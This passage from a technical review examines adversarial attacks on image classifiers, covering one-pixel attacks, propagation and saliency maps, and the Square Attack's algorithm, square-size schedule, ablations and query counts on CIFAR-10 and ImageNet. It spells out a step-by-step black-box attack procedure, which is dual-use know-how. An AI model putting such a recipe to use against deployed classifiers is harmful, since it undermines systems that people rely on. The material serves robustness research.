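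A pixel away from the border falls inside nine overlapping 3 by 3 windows, so changing it alters a 3 by 3 block in each feature map of the first layer. The next layer widens the block to 5 by 5, and after $n$ such layers it is $2n + 1$ wide. A change at the centre of a CIFAR-10 image can therefore reach every position after sixteen layers, or fewer if some layers shrink the feature maps. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that such a layer turns one local change into many small ones across all its outputs, while a convolutional layer limits how far the change can spread.

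This geometry gives only the outer limit of the spread. To measure its strength, Vargas and Su introduced propagation maps. They run the original and the altered image through the same network and subtract the feature maps, layer by layer. At each position $(a,b)$ they then reduce the differences to a single number, either the largest or the mean over all filters:

$$PM^{\max}_i(a,b) = \max_k \left| F_{i,k}(a,b) - F^{adv}_{i,k}(a,b) \right|$$

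$$PM^{avg}_i(a,b) = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_k \left| F_{i,k}(a,b) - F^{adv}_{i,k}(a,b) \right|$$

Here $F_{i,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ in layer $i$ for the original image, $F^{adv}_{i,k}$ is the same map for the altered image, and $n_i$ is the number of filters in the layer. Suppose three filters give 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 at some position before the attack, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 after it. The absolute differences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0, so the maximum is 0.7 and the mean is 0.3. The 2019 preprint omits the absolute-value bars, but the version published in 2020 includes them. Without them, the maximum in this example would be 0.2, because the filter whose response rose would have a difference of −0.7.

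### Spread without success

Vargas and Su applied the method to a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. In their main example, one changed pixel made the network label a picture "automobile". The maximum map starts with a small spot. The disturbance spreads from layer to layer, growing and fading in waves, and in the last layer it strongly affects more than a quarter of the feature map. The differences there come close to the largest values the layer produced for the original image. The mean stays roughly level because only some of the filters respond. All the successful attacks they looked at had similar maps.

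The disturbance also spread through the network in many failed attacks. In one picture of a cat, it faded until almost nothing was left in the last layer. But in a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52% without the label changing. In a picture of an aeroplane, the spread was similar, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Over 1,000 trials, the average disturbance in each layer was nearly the same for the 318 attacks that succeeded and the 682 that failed. A strong spread may be necessary for success, but it does not explain why some attacks succeed and others fail.

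Propagation maps record the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the margin between two classes is one internal feature minus another. A perturbation that raises both features by 5 doesn't change the margin, while one that raises only the second by 1 lowers the margin by 1. The first would still look far brighter on the map.

The starting margin also matters, but it is partly obscured in the confidence figures. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so near 100%, large differences in score become small differences in probability. With only two classes, going from 99% to 52% shrinks the gap between their scores by about 4.5. Going from 99.99%, which rounds to 100%, to 99% shrinks it by about 4.6. The aeroplane pixel could therefore have moved the scores as far as the horse pixel did, but from a larger starting margin.

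Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, tested the role of distance directly by making their own images. Each image showed a single line through the centre, and the network had to decide whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. They trained 75 small convolutional networks to 100% accuracy on every image their procedure could generate, then flipped each pixel of each image, one at a time. This caused errors in all the networks, but only on lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes.

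### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

The second experiment in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and fooled the ResNet on 1,638 and LeNet, a much smaller and older convolutional network, on 2,934. For each success, they applied the same change to the original image at a random pixel and, separately, at one of the eight pixels next to the one that had worked.

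| Test | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of all images | 33% | 59% |
| Same change at a random pixel, share of successful attacks | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel, share of successful attacks | 31.3% | 33.1% |

On the ResNet, about 510 of the 1,638 perturbations still worked when moved by one pixel, compared with about 50 when moved to a random place. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than single pixels or neurons. Neighbouring pixels share most of their windows, so changing either one affects many of the same values. Vargas and Su also cite the similar rates for two very different networks as support.

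The result is solid, but the explanation does not follow from it. A filter applies different weights to two pixels in the same window, so the same change to each can affect its output differently. The similar rates also count slightly against the theory. With 3 by 3 filters, adjacent pixels share five of their nine windows on average, or 56%. With the 5 by 5 filters of the standard LeNet, they share 18 of 25, or 72%. If overlap in the first layer were what mattered, LeNet should have done clearly better, but its lead of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance.

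Any classifier whose sensitivity to a pixel change varies smoothly across the image would produce the same pattern. A linear classifier, for example, has no windows, only one weight per pixel. If the weights at two neighbouring pixels are −0.010 and −0.009, adding 100 to the value of either one lowers the margin by 1.0 or 0.9, enough to overcome a margin of 0.8. A random pixel may have a weight near zero, so the same change there would have little effect. The photographs also contribute, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Adding the same amount to a neighbour gives nearly the same new colour, whereas a random pixel may already be so bright that clipping removes most of the change.

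Repeating the test on a fully connected network or a vision transformer would help distinguish between these explanations. In a vision transformer, two adjacent pixels on opposite sides of a patch border enter the network through different tokens. If shared windows are the explanation, moving the change across a border should weaken the attack more than moving it the same distance within a patch.

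Later searches confirm that vulnerable pixels come in groups. *AESOP* (2023) tried all 256 grey levels at each of the 784 pixel positions in 10,000 MNIST digits. In about 94.5% of the cases it counted, two or more vulnerable pixels were adjacent in a row or column. *AESOP* attributes this to convolution, but all three networks it tested were convolutional, so it cannot rule out other explanations.

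*Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes the evolutionary search to penalise candidates that crowd together. On a ResNet18, this search found an average of 37 pixels per vulnerable CIFAR-10 image that could each fool the network alone. Ten runs of the ordinary attack combined found an average of 1.3, because its population converges on the best pixel. The 37 pixels make up 3.6% of the image, so a randomly chosen pixel would be one of them about as often as the random moves of Vargas and Su succeeded. This comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues let the search choose a new colour for each pixel.

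### The centre of the picture and the object in it

When Vargas and Su averaged the propagation maps of their 318 successful attacks, the changed pixels clustered near the centre of the image. In the failed attacks, the changed pixels lay farther out and were more evenly spread. Objects in CIFAR-10 usually sit in the middle, so the successful pixels may lie on the object, and the network may be sensitive to it.

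But the architecture also favours the centre. With the usual border of zeros around the picture, a corner pixel falls inside only four 3 by 3 windows, against nine for an interior pixel, and its effect has fewer routes through the later layers. In the *AESOP* experiment, only 3.9% of the attacks fell on the two outermost rings of pixels, which make up 26.5% of the image. MNIST digits are centred on an empty background, so this figure cannot separate the two explanations either. For the digit 1, however, many of the vulnerable pixels formed a vertical band along the stroke, which a general preference for the centre would not produce.

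Zhao and colleagues separated the object from the background in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using segmentation software with human help, and counted the vulnerable pixels in each part.

| Network | Vulnerable pixels in the background | Vulnerable images with at least one such pixel | Average loss of confidence, object pixels | Average loss of confidence, background pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 29.2% | 60.6% | 74.1 points | 58.3 points |
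| Network in Network | 39.6% | 67.1% | 64.1 points | 58.1 points |
| VGG16 | 34.7% | 66.1% | 55.2 points | 47.3 points |

Most of the vulnerable pixels are on the object, and changing them has a larger effect than changing those in the background. Whether an object pixel is more likely to be vulnerable than a background pixel depends on how much of the picture the object fills. On the ResNet18, it would be about 2.4 times as likely if the background took up half of a typical image, but almost equally likely if the background took up only 30%. The search also pushes its candidates apart, which may send more of them into the background.

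The location of the pixels that changed the label varied with the classes. Pixels that turned cats into dogs, or dogs into cats, were mostly on the animal, while ships often became planes through changes to the background. Zhao and colleagues found sky in 81% of a sample of plane pictures and 62% of ship pictures. Background that helps to tell the classes apart can evidently be a weak point as well. Even an empty background can be vulnerable, since most of the successful flips in the line images of Kügler and colleagues were some distance from the line.

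The positions of vulnerable pixels also depend heavily on the network. Only 1.2% of the vulnerable pixels that Zhao and colleagues found were common to all three networks, although 9.8% of the images were vulnerable in all three. A single successful pixel is therefore weak evidence of how another classifier would respond to the same image, which is one reason Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over many networks.

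### Does the pixel distract the network?

Vargas and Su also proposed a broader idea, the conflicting saliency hypothesis. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most alter a class's score. They suggested that an adversarial example disturbs this map enough to change the label, and compared the attack to a magician who draws the audience's eyes to one hand while doing the trick with the other. They left open how saliency maps relate to propagation maps.

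Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, comparing the pixel attack with PGD. Besides saliency maps, they used Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps of a late layer. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that support a given class.

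They report that the pixel attack moved the bright region of the heat maps either towards the altered pixel or away from it, while PGD spread the saliency out. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a prediction that allows movement in either direction is hard to refute, and the evidence consists of example images without counts. They also observed that the pixel attack left the maps for the correct class almost unchanged and mostly changed the map for the wrong class. This counts against the hypothesis, because the pixel seems to have added evidence for the wrong answer rather than distracted the network from the right one.

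More recent work on other attacks has added examples, but no decisive test. *STROKE* (2026), which covers about 2% of a picture with thin strokes, and *XSPA* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and text, both show heat maps that often shift away from the object. *IAP* (2025), which adds a barely visible patch to the picture, is more useful because it counts how often the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map falls outside the patch. This happened in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50 and in more than 70% on the other networks. However, the brightest point would usually fall outside a small patch by chance anyway.

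Even a clear shift in a heat map would not reveal the cause of an error. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) shows mathematically that ordinary random noise also shifts these maps in convolutional networks. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes how to train networks whose heat maps misleadingly point to the edges of the image. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to illustrate its attack but cautions that the method does not establish what caused a prediction.

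A network can also misclassify an image without its heat map shifting away from the right object. In *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a network trained to resist attacks lost accuracy as the perturbation budget rose from 0.05 to 0.15, while the brightest region of the heat map stayed in roughly the same place on the objects shown. These were selected images and a different kind of attack, so they do not refute the hypothesis for single pixels.

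## The Square Attack

The Square Attack can change every pixel in a picture, but only by a small amount, whereas the one-pixel attack can change a very small part of the picture by any amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the Square Attack for the $l_\infty$ budget and added a version for the $l_2$ budget. Both versions are plain random search, and their speed comes from how they draw each random change.

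### The algorithm under an $l_\infty$ budget

The attacker has a picture $x$ that is $w$ pixels wide and high, its correct label, a budget $\epsilon$ and a limit of $N$ queries. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes to the picture. Each column of pixels is one stripe, and each of its three colour channels goes up or down by the full $\epsilon$, at random. Query the classifier and record the margin loss.
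2. Look up the side $h$ of the next square in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose the square's position at random from all the places where it fits inside the picture.
4. For each colour channel, draw either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ with equal chance, and add it to every pixel in the square.
5. Project the result back into the budget by clipping every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
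6. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if the margin loss is lower than before, and otherwise return to the old one. Stop if the loss is below zero or the queries have run out. If not, go back to step 2.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 4 is twice the budget, so after clipping it overwrites the perturbation already in the square. For example, in a four-by-four grey image with every pixel at 0.50 and a budget of 0.05, stripes of up, down, down, up make every row 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55. If the attack then places a two-by-two square in the top left corner and draws −0.10, the upper two rows become 0.45, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, and clipping raises the 0.35 to 0.45. All four pixels in the square are now 0.05 below their original value, whether the stripes had raised or lowered them.

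Every value therefore stays at one end of its allowed range, unless that would take it past black or white. A value of 0.98, for example, can rise only to 1.00. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful $l_\infty$ perturbations usually have nearly all their values at the limit. It reduces the search to choosing a plus or a minus for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attack can correct a bad choice.

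Step 3 changes the middle of the image more often than the edges. A 50 × 50 square has 30,625 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image. Of these, 2,500 cover any given pixel near the centre, but only one covers a given corner pixel. The corners will usually keep their initial stripes, while the centre may change many times.

### How the squares shrink

The schedule starts from a share $p$ of the picture's pixels, and the side of the square is $\sqrt{p \cdot w^2}$, rounded to the nearest whole number. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves $p$ eight times. For a 224-pixel image and a starting share of 0.05, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used on ImageNet, this gives:

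| Up to iteration | Share of the picture | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Early in the search, when there is still much to gain, large squares make large changes to the loss. Later, a large square would undo more good changes than it adds, so smaller squares are more likely to be accepted.

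The starting share is the only setting to choose, and its value matters little on an undefended network. With values from 0.0125 to 0.4, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20. An attacker who cannot see inside the network needs an attack that works without tuning, because testing settings would use up queries.

The schedule does depend on the query limit, though. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) point out in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* that the share of the image each square covers is halved at fixed percentages of the limit, so an attacker with 500 queries shrinks the squares twenty times sooner than one with 10,000. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, starts at a share of 0.8 and stops after 5,000 queries, but keeps the halving points of a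 10,000-query run. On a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, its squares end at four pixels a side, while the original schedule, which starts at 0.3 by default for that dataset, ends at single pixels.

### Moving perturbation under an $l_2$ budget

Once an attack has used its whole $l_2$ budget, it can strengthen the perturbation in one place only by weakening it somewhere else. The $l_2$ version therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen it in the other.

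The squares of the lengths add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the perturbation has a total length of 5, and in one colour channel it has length 0.3 in the window that gains and 0.4 in the window that loses. After the move, it has length $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ in the first window and 0 in the second, and the total is still 5. If clipping to the valid range shortened the perturbation in an earlier step, the attack also adds the missing length here.

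The gaining window also gets a new pattern. In each channel, the attack scales its old content $\nu$ and a fixed pattern $\eta$ to length 1, adds them with a random sign $\rho$, and stretches the sum to the available length $\epsilon_{\text{avail}}$:

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_{\text{avail}}\, \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad u = \rho\, \frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|_2} + \frac{\nu}{\|\nu\|_2}$$

The pattern has two halves, one positive and one negative, each with a sharp peak. In a window eight pixels wide, the value is 1.46 at the peak, 0.46 one pixel away, then 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. Andriushchenko and colleagues modelled the pattern on known $l_2$ perturbations, which tend to change a few places strongly and the rest slightly. The search starts from a five-by-five grid of these patterns instead of stripes.

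Simplifying the pattern to a single peak makes the attack only slightly less efficient. On ResNet-50, the full design needed 616 queries on average, and the single-peak version needed 650. Repeating the standard attack with ten different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 12, so the full design's gain is small and only just distinguishable from noise. Giving every pixel of the pattern its own random sign raised the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3% of images.

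The $l_2$ version is also the weaker of the two. Against three ImageNet networks with a budget of 5, it failed on 7.1%, 0.7% and 0.8% of images. It still did better than SimBA, an earlier search attack that failed on 35.5%, 12.7% and 7.9%. SimBA adds small steps in directions at right angles to one another, so no later step can undo an earlier one, and its success rate stops rising once it has used up the budget. But SimBA did better when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, failing on 25.5% of images compared with 33.5% for the $l_2$ Square Attack.

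### Why squares?

Earlier attacks had already used square tiles, but on a fixed grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues give a reason for the shape that comes from the first layer of a convolutional network. A filter of $s$ by $s$ pixels responds most strongly to a perturbation when all the pixels in its window have changed. An attacker who can change only a certain number of pixels should therefore arrange them so that the filter fits completely inside the changed area in as many positions as possible. In a rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels, the number of such positions is

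$$(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1).$$

With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, the options are:

| Shape | Complete filter positions |
|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4 by 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 by 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 by 18 | 0 |

Scattered pixels would usually leave no position where a 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside the changed area. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the same number of pixels has more of these positions than a square. If the number of pixels isn't a perfect square, the best shape is as close to a square as possible, with any left-over pixels in a row along one side. Forty pixels, for example, make a 6 by 6 square with 16 positions and a row of four that adds two more, for a total of 18.

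This argument is based on the number of places where a filter could respond at full strength, whether or not it does. A filter responds fully only if the change at each pixel has the same sign as the filter's weight there. Within each channel, the Square Attack gives all the pixels in a square the same sign, but many filters detect edges, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. If a filter's weights add up to zero in each channel, it responds to a uniform square only along the border. The argument would therefore apply at least as well to an attack that chose each pixel's sign separately, yet such an attack turned out to be slower.

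Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the single sign differently. The gradient of the loss often has the same sign across neighbouring pixels. Suppose it equals 1 at all 36 pixels of a 6 by 6 square. Changing every pixel by one unit in the same direction raises or lowers the loss by 36. If each pixel's sign is chosen at random, most of the effects cancel, and the average size of the change is about 4.8. When the uniform square has the wrong sign, which happens half the time, the attack rejects it. This explanation doesn't involve filters, and would hold for any classifier whose gradients come in patches of one sign.

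In one experiment, the attack succeeded on every image against networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters apply to pixels with gaps between them. The averages ranged from 48 to 86 queries, about as many as for ordinary networks. This is only a weak test of the filter argument, which concerns the first layer, because these networks use dilation in their later layers.

### What the convergence result promises

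Random search can get stuck, so it is worth knowing whether it must eventually make progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a result about minimising a function $g$, here the loss as a function of the image. They assume that $g$ is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that the search never has to clip. The random updates $\delta_t$ must average to zero and meet two further conditions:

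$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2\, C, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\, \gamma_t\, \|v\|_2 \ \text{ for every direction } v.$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ are positive constants. The condition on the left keeps the updates short. The one on the right requires them to point partly along every possible direction, so that the search can feel a slope wherever it lies. With steps of size $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ in a run of $T$ steps,

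$$\min_{t \le T}\ \mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{\gamma \tilde{C} \sqrt{T}} \left( g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\, g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2} \right).$$

The proof starts with a single step. Because $g$ is smooth, an update changes the loss by at most the update's inner product with the gradient, $\langle \nabla g, \delta_t \rangle$, plus a curvature penalty of $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta_t\|_2^2$. The inner product averages to zero, but the search rejects updates that raise the loss. In expectation, each step therefore lowers the loss by at least half the average absolute value of the inner product, minus the penalty. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

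The right-hand side shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The bound guarantees a point where the loss is nearly flat. This point need not be an adversarial example, because the search could settle in a shallow local minimum where the classifier is still correct.

Image size affects the bound through $\tilde{C}$, which is proportional to $h^2/w^2$, the share of the image inside the square. In a 224-pixel image, this share is 5% for a square of side 50 and 0.02% for a square of side 3. If the image doubles in width and height while the square stays the same size, $\tilde{C}$ falls to a quarter. Other things being equal, the bound is then four times as large, and offsetting the increase takes sixteen times as many steps. If the square grows with the image, its share stays the same, but each update is longer. With the best choice of $\gamma$, the bound then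 only doubles, and offsetting the increase takes four times as many steps.

The attack as people use it does not meet the condition on directions. Suppose the direction $v$ is a checkerboard of +1s and −1s. Any two-by-two square covers two of each, so a uniform change to the square has no component along $v$, and a search with such squares could not detect a slope in that direction. For squares of side three, repeating columns of +1, −1 and 0 have the same effect. The printed formula for the checkerboard gives the pixel in row $k$ and column $l$ the value $(-1)^{kl}$, but these values don't cancel over a two-by-two square. The exponent should almost certainly be $k + l$.

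Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore prove the result for a variant that gives each value in the square its own random sign and lets squares wrap around the edges of the image. This variant meets both conditions but is slower than the Square Attack itself.

The evidence that the attack works is experimental, since even for the variant, the theorem describes a different setting from the experiments. Common networks such as ResNet-50 use an activation function with a kink, so they aren't smooth as the theorem requires, and neither is the margin loss at points where the runner-up class changes. The theorem also requires smaller steps in longer runs, while the attack always changes values by $2\epsilon$ and shrinks the square instead. Shrinking the square doesn't have the same effect as shrinking the step, because in the published bounds the guaranteed alignment and the penalty are both proportional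 to the square's area.

### Which parts of the design matter

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested what each design choice contributes by replacing parts of the attack one after another and running each version against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Every version succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries, so they differ only in the number of queries they needed.

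| Shape of the update | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per value | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
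| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the same number of pixels into a square cuts the average from 401 to 153, the largest single improvement. Using one sign per channel then roughly halves it, to 73. The same change of signs helps scattered pixels much less, cutting the average from 401 to 339. This difference would be expected if neighbouring pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign, because scattered pixels are not neighbours.

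The advantage of squares over rectangles, 73 queries against 93, is less clear evidence for the filter argument. The rectangles had random side lengths, and their area matched the square's only on average. About 72% of them are smaller than the square, and a few are much larger. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of shape and size.

*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested adding several squares per step on three ImageNet networks. The attack needed more queries, and its failure rate hardly improved.

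The stripes mainly speed up the easy cases. With square updates, they reduce the median number of queries from 26 to 11 and the average from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels, they reduce the median from 132 to 48 but leave the average about the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such fine patterns, but they do not explain why vertical stripes work better than horizontal ones. The method does not require stripes, and Menn and colleagues used a version that starts from an unchanged image.

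### Query counts on ImageNet

The main comparison used the same budget of 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale and leaves a visible pattern. Each attack was allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The averages include only successful attacks, and failure rates are in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (gradient estimation) | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
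| CMA (evolution on a grid of tiles) | 630 (0.8%) | 270 (0.0%) | 219 (0.1%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

The Square Attack needed fewer queries on average than any other method and failed least often. These averages exclude failures, which favors attacks that fail more often. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the Inception v3 averages would be about 226 for the Square Attack and 566 for SignHunter.

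The Square Attack's median query counts were 24, 11 and 1. The first query tests only the stripes, which are random and don't depend on the image. The median of 1 therefore means that VGG-16 misclassified at least half of the images before the attack had placed any squares or done any searching.

An experiment by Roith and colleagues supports this reading. They combined the stripes with other search methods, including the natural evolution strategy. That attack did badly on VGG-16. It failed on 14.9% of images and needed an average of 2,035 queries for the rest, though its median was still one query.

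On ResNet-50, half of the attacks ended by the eleventh query, when the squares had just begun to shrink. The later rows of the size schedule matter only for the minority of difficult images, which also raise the average number of queries far above the median.

These low counts depend on the generous budget. With 4/255, less than a third as much, the perturbations are practically invisible, and the attack has to work harder:

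| Network | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,013 | 391 | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 652 | 213 | 0.3% |
| VGG-16 | 424 | 115 | 0.5% |

The median of 115 on VGG-16 shows that stripes alone no longer fool it on most images.

Targeted attacks are also slower. With the larger budget and up to 100,000 queries, the Square Attack reached the chosen label on every image for Inception v3, but it took 4,584 queries on average, compared with 6,662 for the best competing attack. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the cross-entropy of the chosen class. They suspect that the margin loss works poorly here because the highest-scoring other class keeps switching among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image undo one another.

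### One candidate or many

Roith and colleagues tested whether a population of candidates, which had helped in one-pixel attacks on ImageNet, would also help in attacks that use squares. They ran consensus-based optimisation with a population of ten and the same random squares.

This method came close to the Square Attack but did not beat it, averaging 227, 96 and 40 queries on Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, compared with 197, 73 and 31 for the Square Attack. Part of the difference may come from the way this method averages its candidates. Where one candidate raises a value by $\epsilon$ and another lowers it by $\epsilon$, the average leaves some of the budget unused. Variety is also less necessary than in the one-pixel attack, because a poorly placed square wastes only one query and all the good squares found so far remain in place.

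### Better shapes and better schedules

Later work has replaced nearly every part of the design. Yatsura and colleagues kept the squares but trained two small neural networks to choose their size and colour. The size network receives the number of queries used so far and the recent acceptance rate, so it can keep the squares large until few changes succeed. The colour network learns which of the eight sign combinations to favour. Positions are still chosen uniformly at random. They trained both networks by backpropagation, with full access to one CIFAR-10 classifier, but the resulting Meta Square Attack doesn't need gradients from the other classifiers it attacks. It outperformed the hand-made schedules on many networks, mostly defended ones, and also on ImageNet, which was not used in training.

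The best starting pattern also depends on the task. When Croce and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to add a small, clearly visible patch to the picture, starting with random squares worked better than starting with stripes. Adding updates that change only one colour channel helped further.

A more basic objection is that squares ignore the content of the image. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) replaced them with superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colours. A superpixel might be a piece of sky or part of a dog's ear. To justify the choice, they compared many ways of dividing an image while keeping the search method the same. The attack worked best with regions that were both compact and uniform in colour. The argument for squares also supports using compact regions, but it does not cover uniform colour.

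Their attack starts by raising every value in the picture by $\epsilon$. It divides the picture into a few large superpixels, visits each one in random order in each colour channel, and flips the sign of its perturbation. It keeps a flip unless the loss gets worse. After visiting all the superpixels, it divides the picture about four times as finely and repeats the process. The regions therefore shrink as in the Square Attack, but this attack visits every region before returning to any of them.

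Oe and colleagues tested 19 ImageNet models, most of them defended, with a budget of 4/255. With 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack raised the success rate by an average of 2.10 percentage points over the best earlier attack on each model. On an undefended ResNet-50, the rate rose from 84.64% for the Square Attack to 87.28%. With 100 queries, the two attacks were nearly level on that network, at 47.56% and 47.52%, and SignHunter did better, at 50.08%. All these rates include images that the model misclassified without an attack, so they overstate what the attacks achieved but not the differences between them.

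Superpixels make the perturbations harder to learn from. Because the regions follow the colours of the picture, the object's outline can appear in the perturbation regardless of what the network responds to. Randomly placed squares don't start with such an outline.

### Learning from rejected queries

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, an attack that tries to make use of the queries that random search spends on rejected changes. RIBA keeps a mean and a spread for every value of the perturbation and draws complete perturbations from this distribution. It stores each one with its score and trains a very small neural network to predict the scores. It then backpropagates through this network to shift the distribution towards perturbations with better predicted scores, without using any queries.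 Between queries, it updates the network 40 times and the distribution 120 times, so it saves queries by doing more computation of its own.

| Network and budget | Square Attack, average (median) | RIBA, average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 147 (67) | 107 (50) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | 221 (31) | 239 (66) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | 204 (102) | 311 (79) |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images in every case. RIBA is better on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues also tuned its settings. On Inception v3, the Square Attack needs clearly fewer queries on typical images, but RIBA needs fewer on the hardest 5%, averaging 2,069 against the Square Attack's 2,779. This fits the design of both methods. The Square Attack's stripes and large squares fool the classifier on easy images right away, whereas RIBA's learned model of the loss takes longer to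 become useful.

*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares the Square Attack with a general-purpose optimiser that is also gradient-free. The Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images tested from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other method matched it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and succeeded less often on ImageNet, but its perturbations were much smaller on all three datasets. The Square Attack does not minimise its perturbations, since it uses the full budget from the first query.

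### Squares and vision transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the squares and stripes for convolutional networks, before vision transformers came into use, but square updates appear to work well on transformers too. The Square Attack fooled ViT-B/16, a vision transformer in the table above, on 99.9% of images. It took an average of 204 queries, slightly fewer than on the convolutional Inception v3 and about a third fewer than RIBA.

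The Square Attack's median is less favourable, rising from 31 on Inception v3 to 102 on the transformer, while RIBA's rises only from 66 to 79. Krone and colleagues conclude that the stripes are inefficient against transformers. This is plausible, because the ablation on ResNet-50 showed that the stripes mostly affect the median. But the comparison involves only one transformer, and the two attacks differ in much more than how they start. Running the Square Attack on the same transformer with and without stripes would test this directly.

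The filter argument also needs adjusting, because a vision transformer of this type applies the same weights to each 16 by 16 patch, much like a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. A filter that moves one pixel at a time can fit inside any large enough square, wherever the square is, but the patches have fixed borders. A square of side 50 always contains between four and nine complete patches. Once the side has shrunk to 18, only about 3% of positions contain even one. Most of the small squares cross a patch border, though compact updates still concentrate their effect on few patches.

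Oe and colleagues found that using superpixels instead of squares raised the success rate by 2.3 and 2.2 points on two vision transformers, and by 2.5 points on a convolutional network of similar robustness, so squares were at no special disadvantage on the transformers. These results add only a little here, because both transformers were defended models that begin with ordinary convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches.

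## Search attacks on defended classifiers

Most of the networks in the last section had no defence. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for these attacks. A network that resists an attack after this training may have few adversarial examples within the budget, or it may have many that the attack fails to find.

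### Gradient masking

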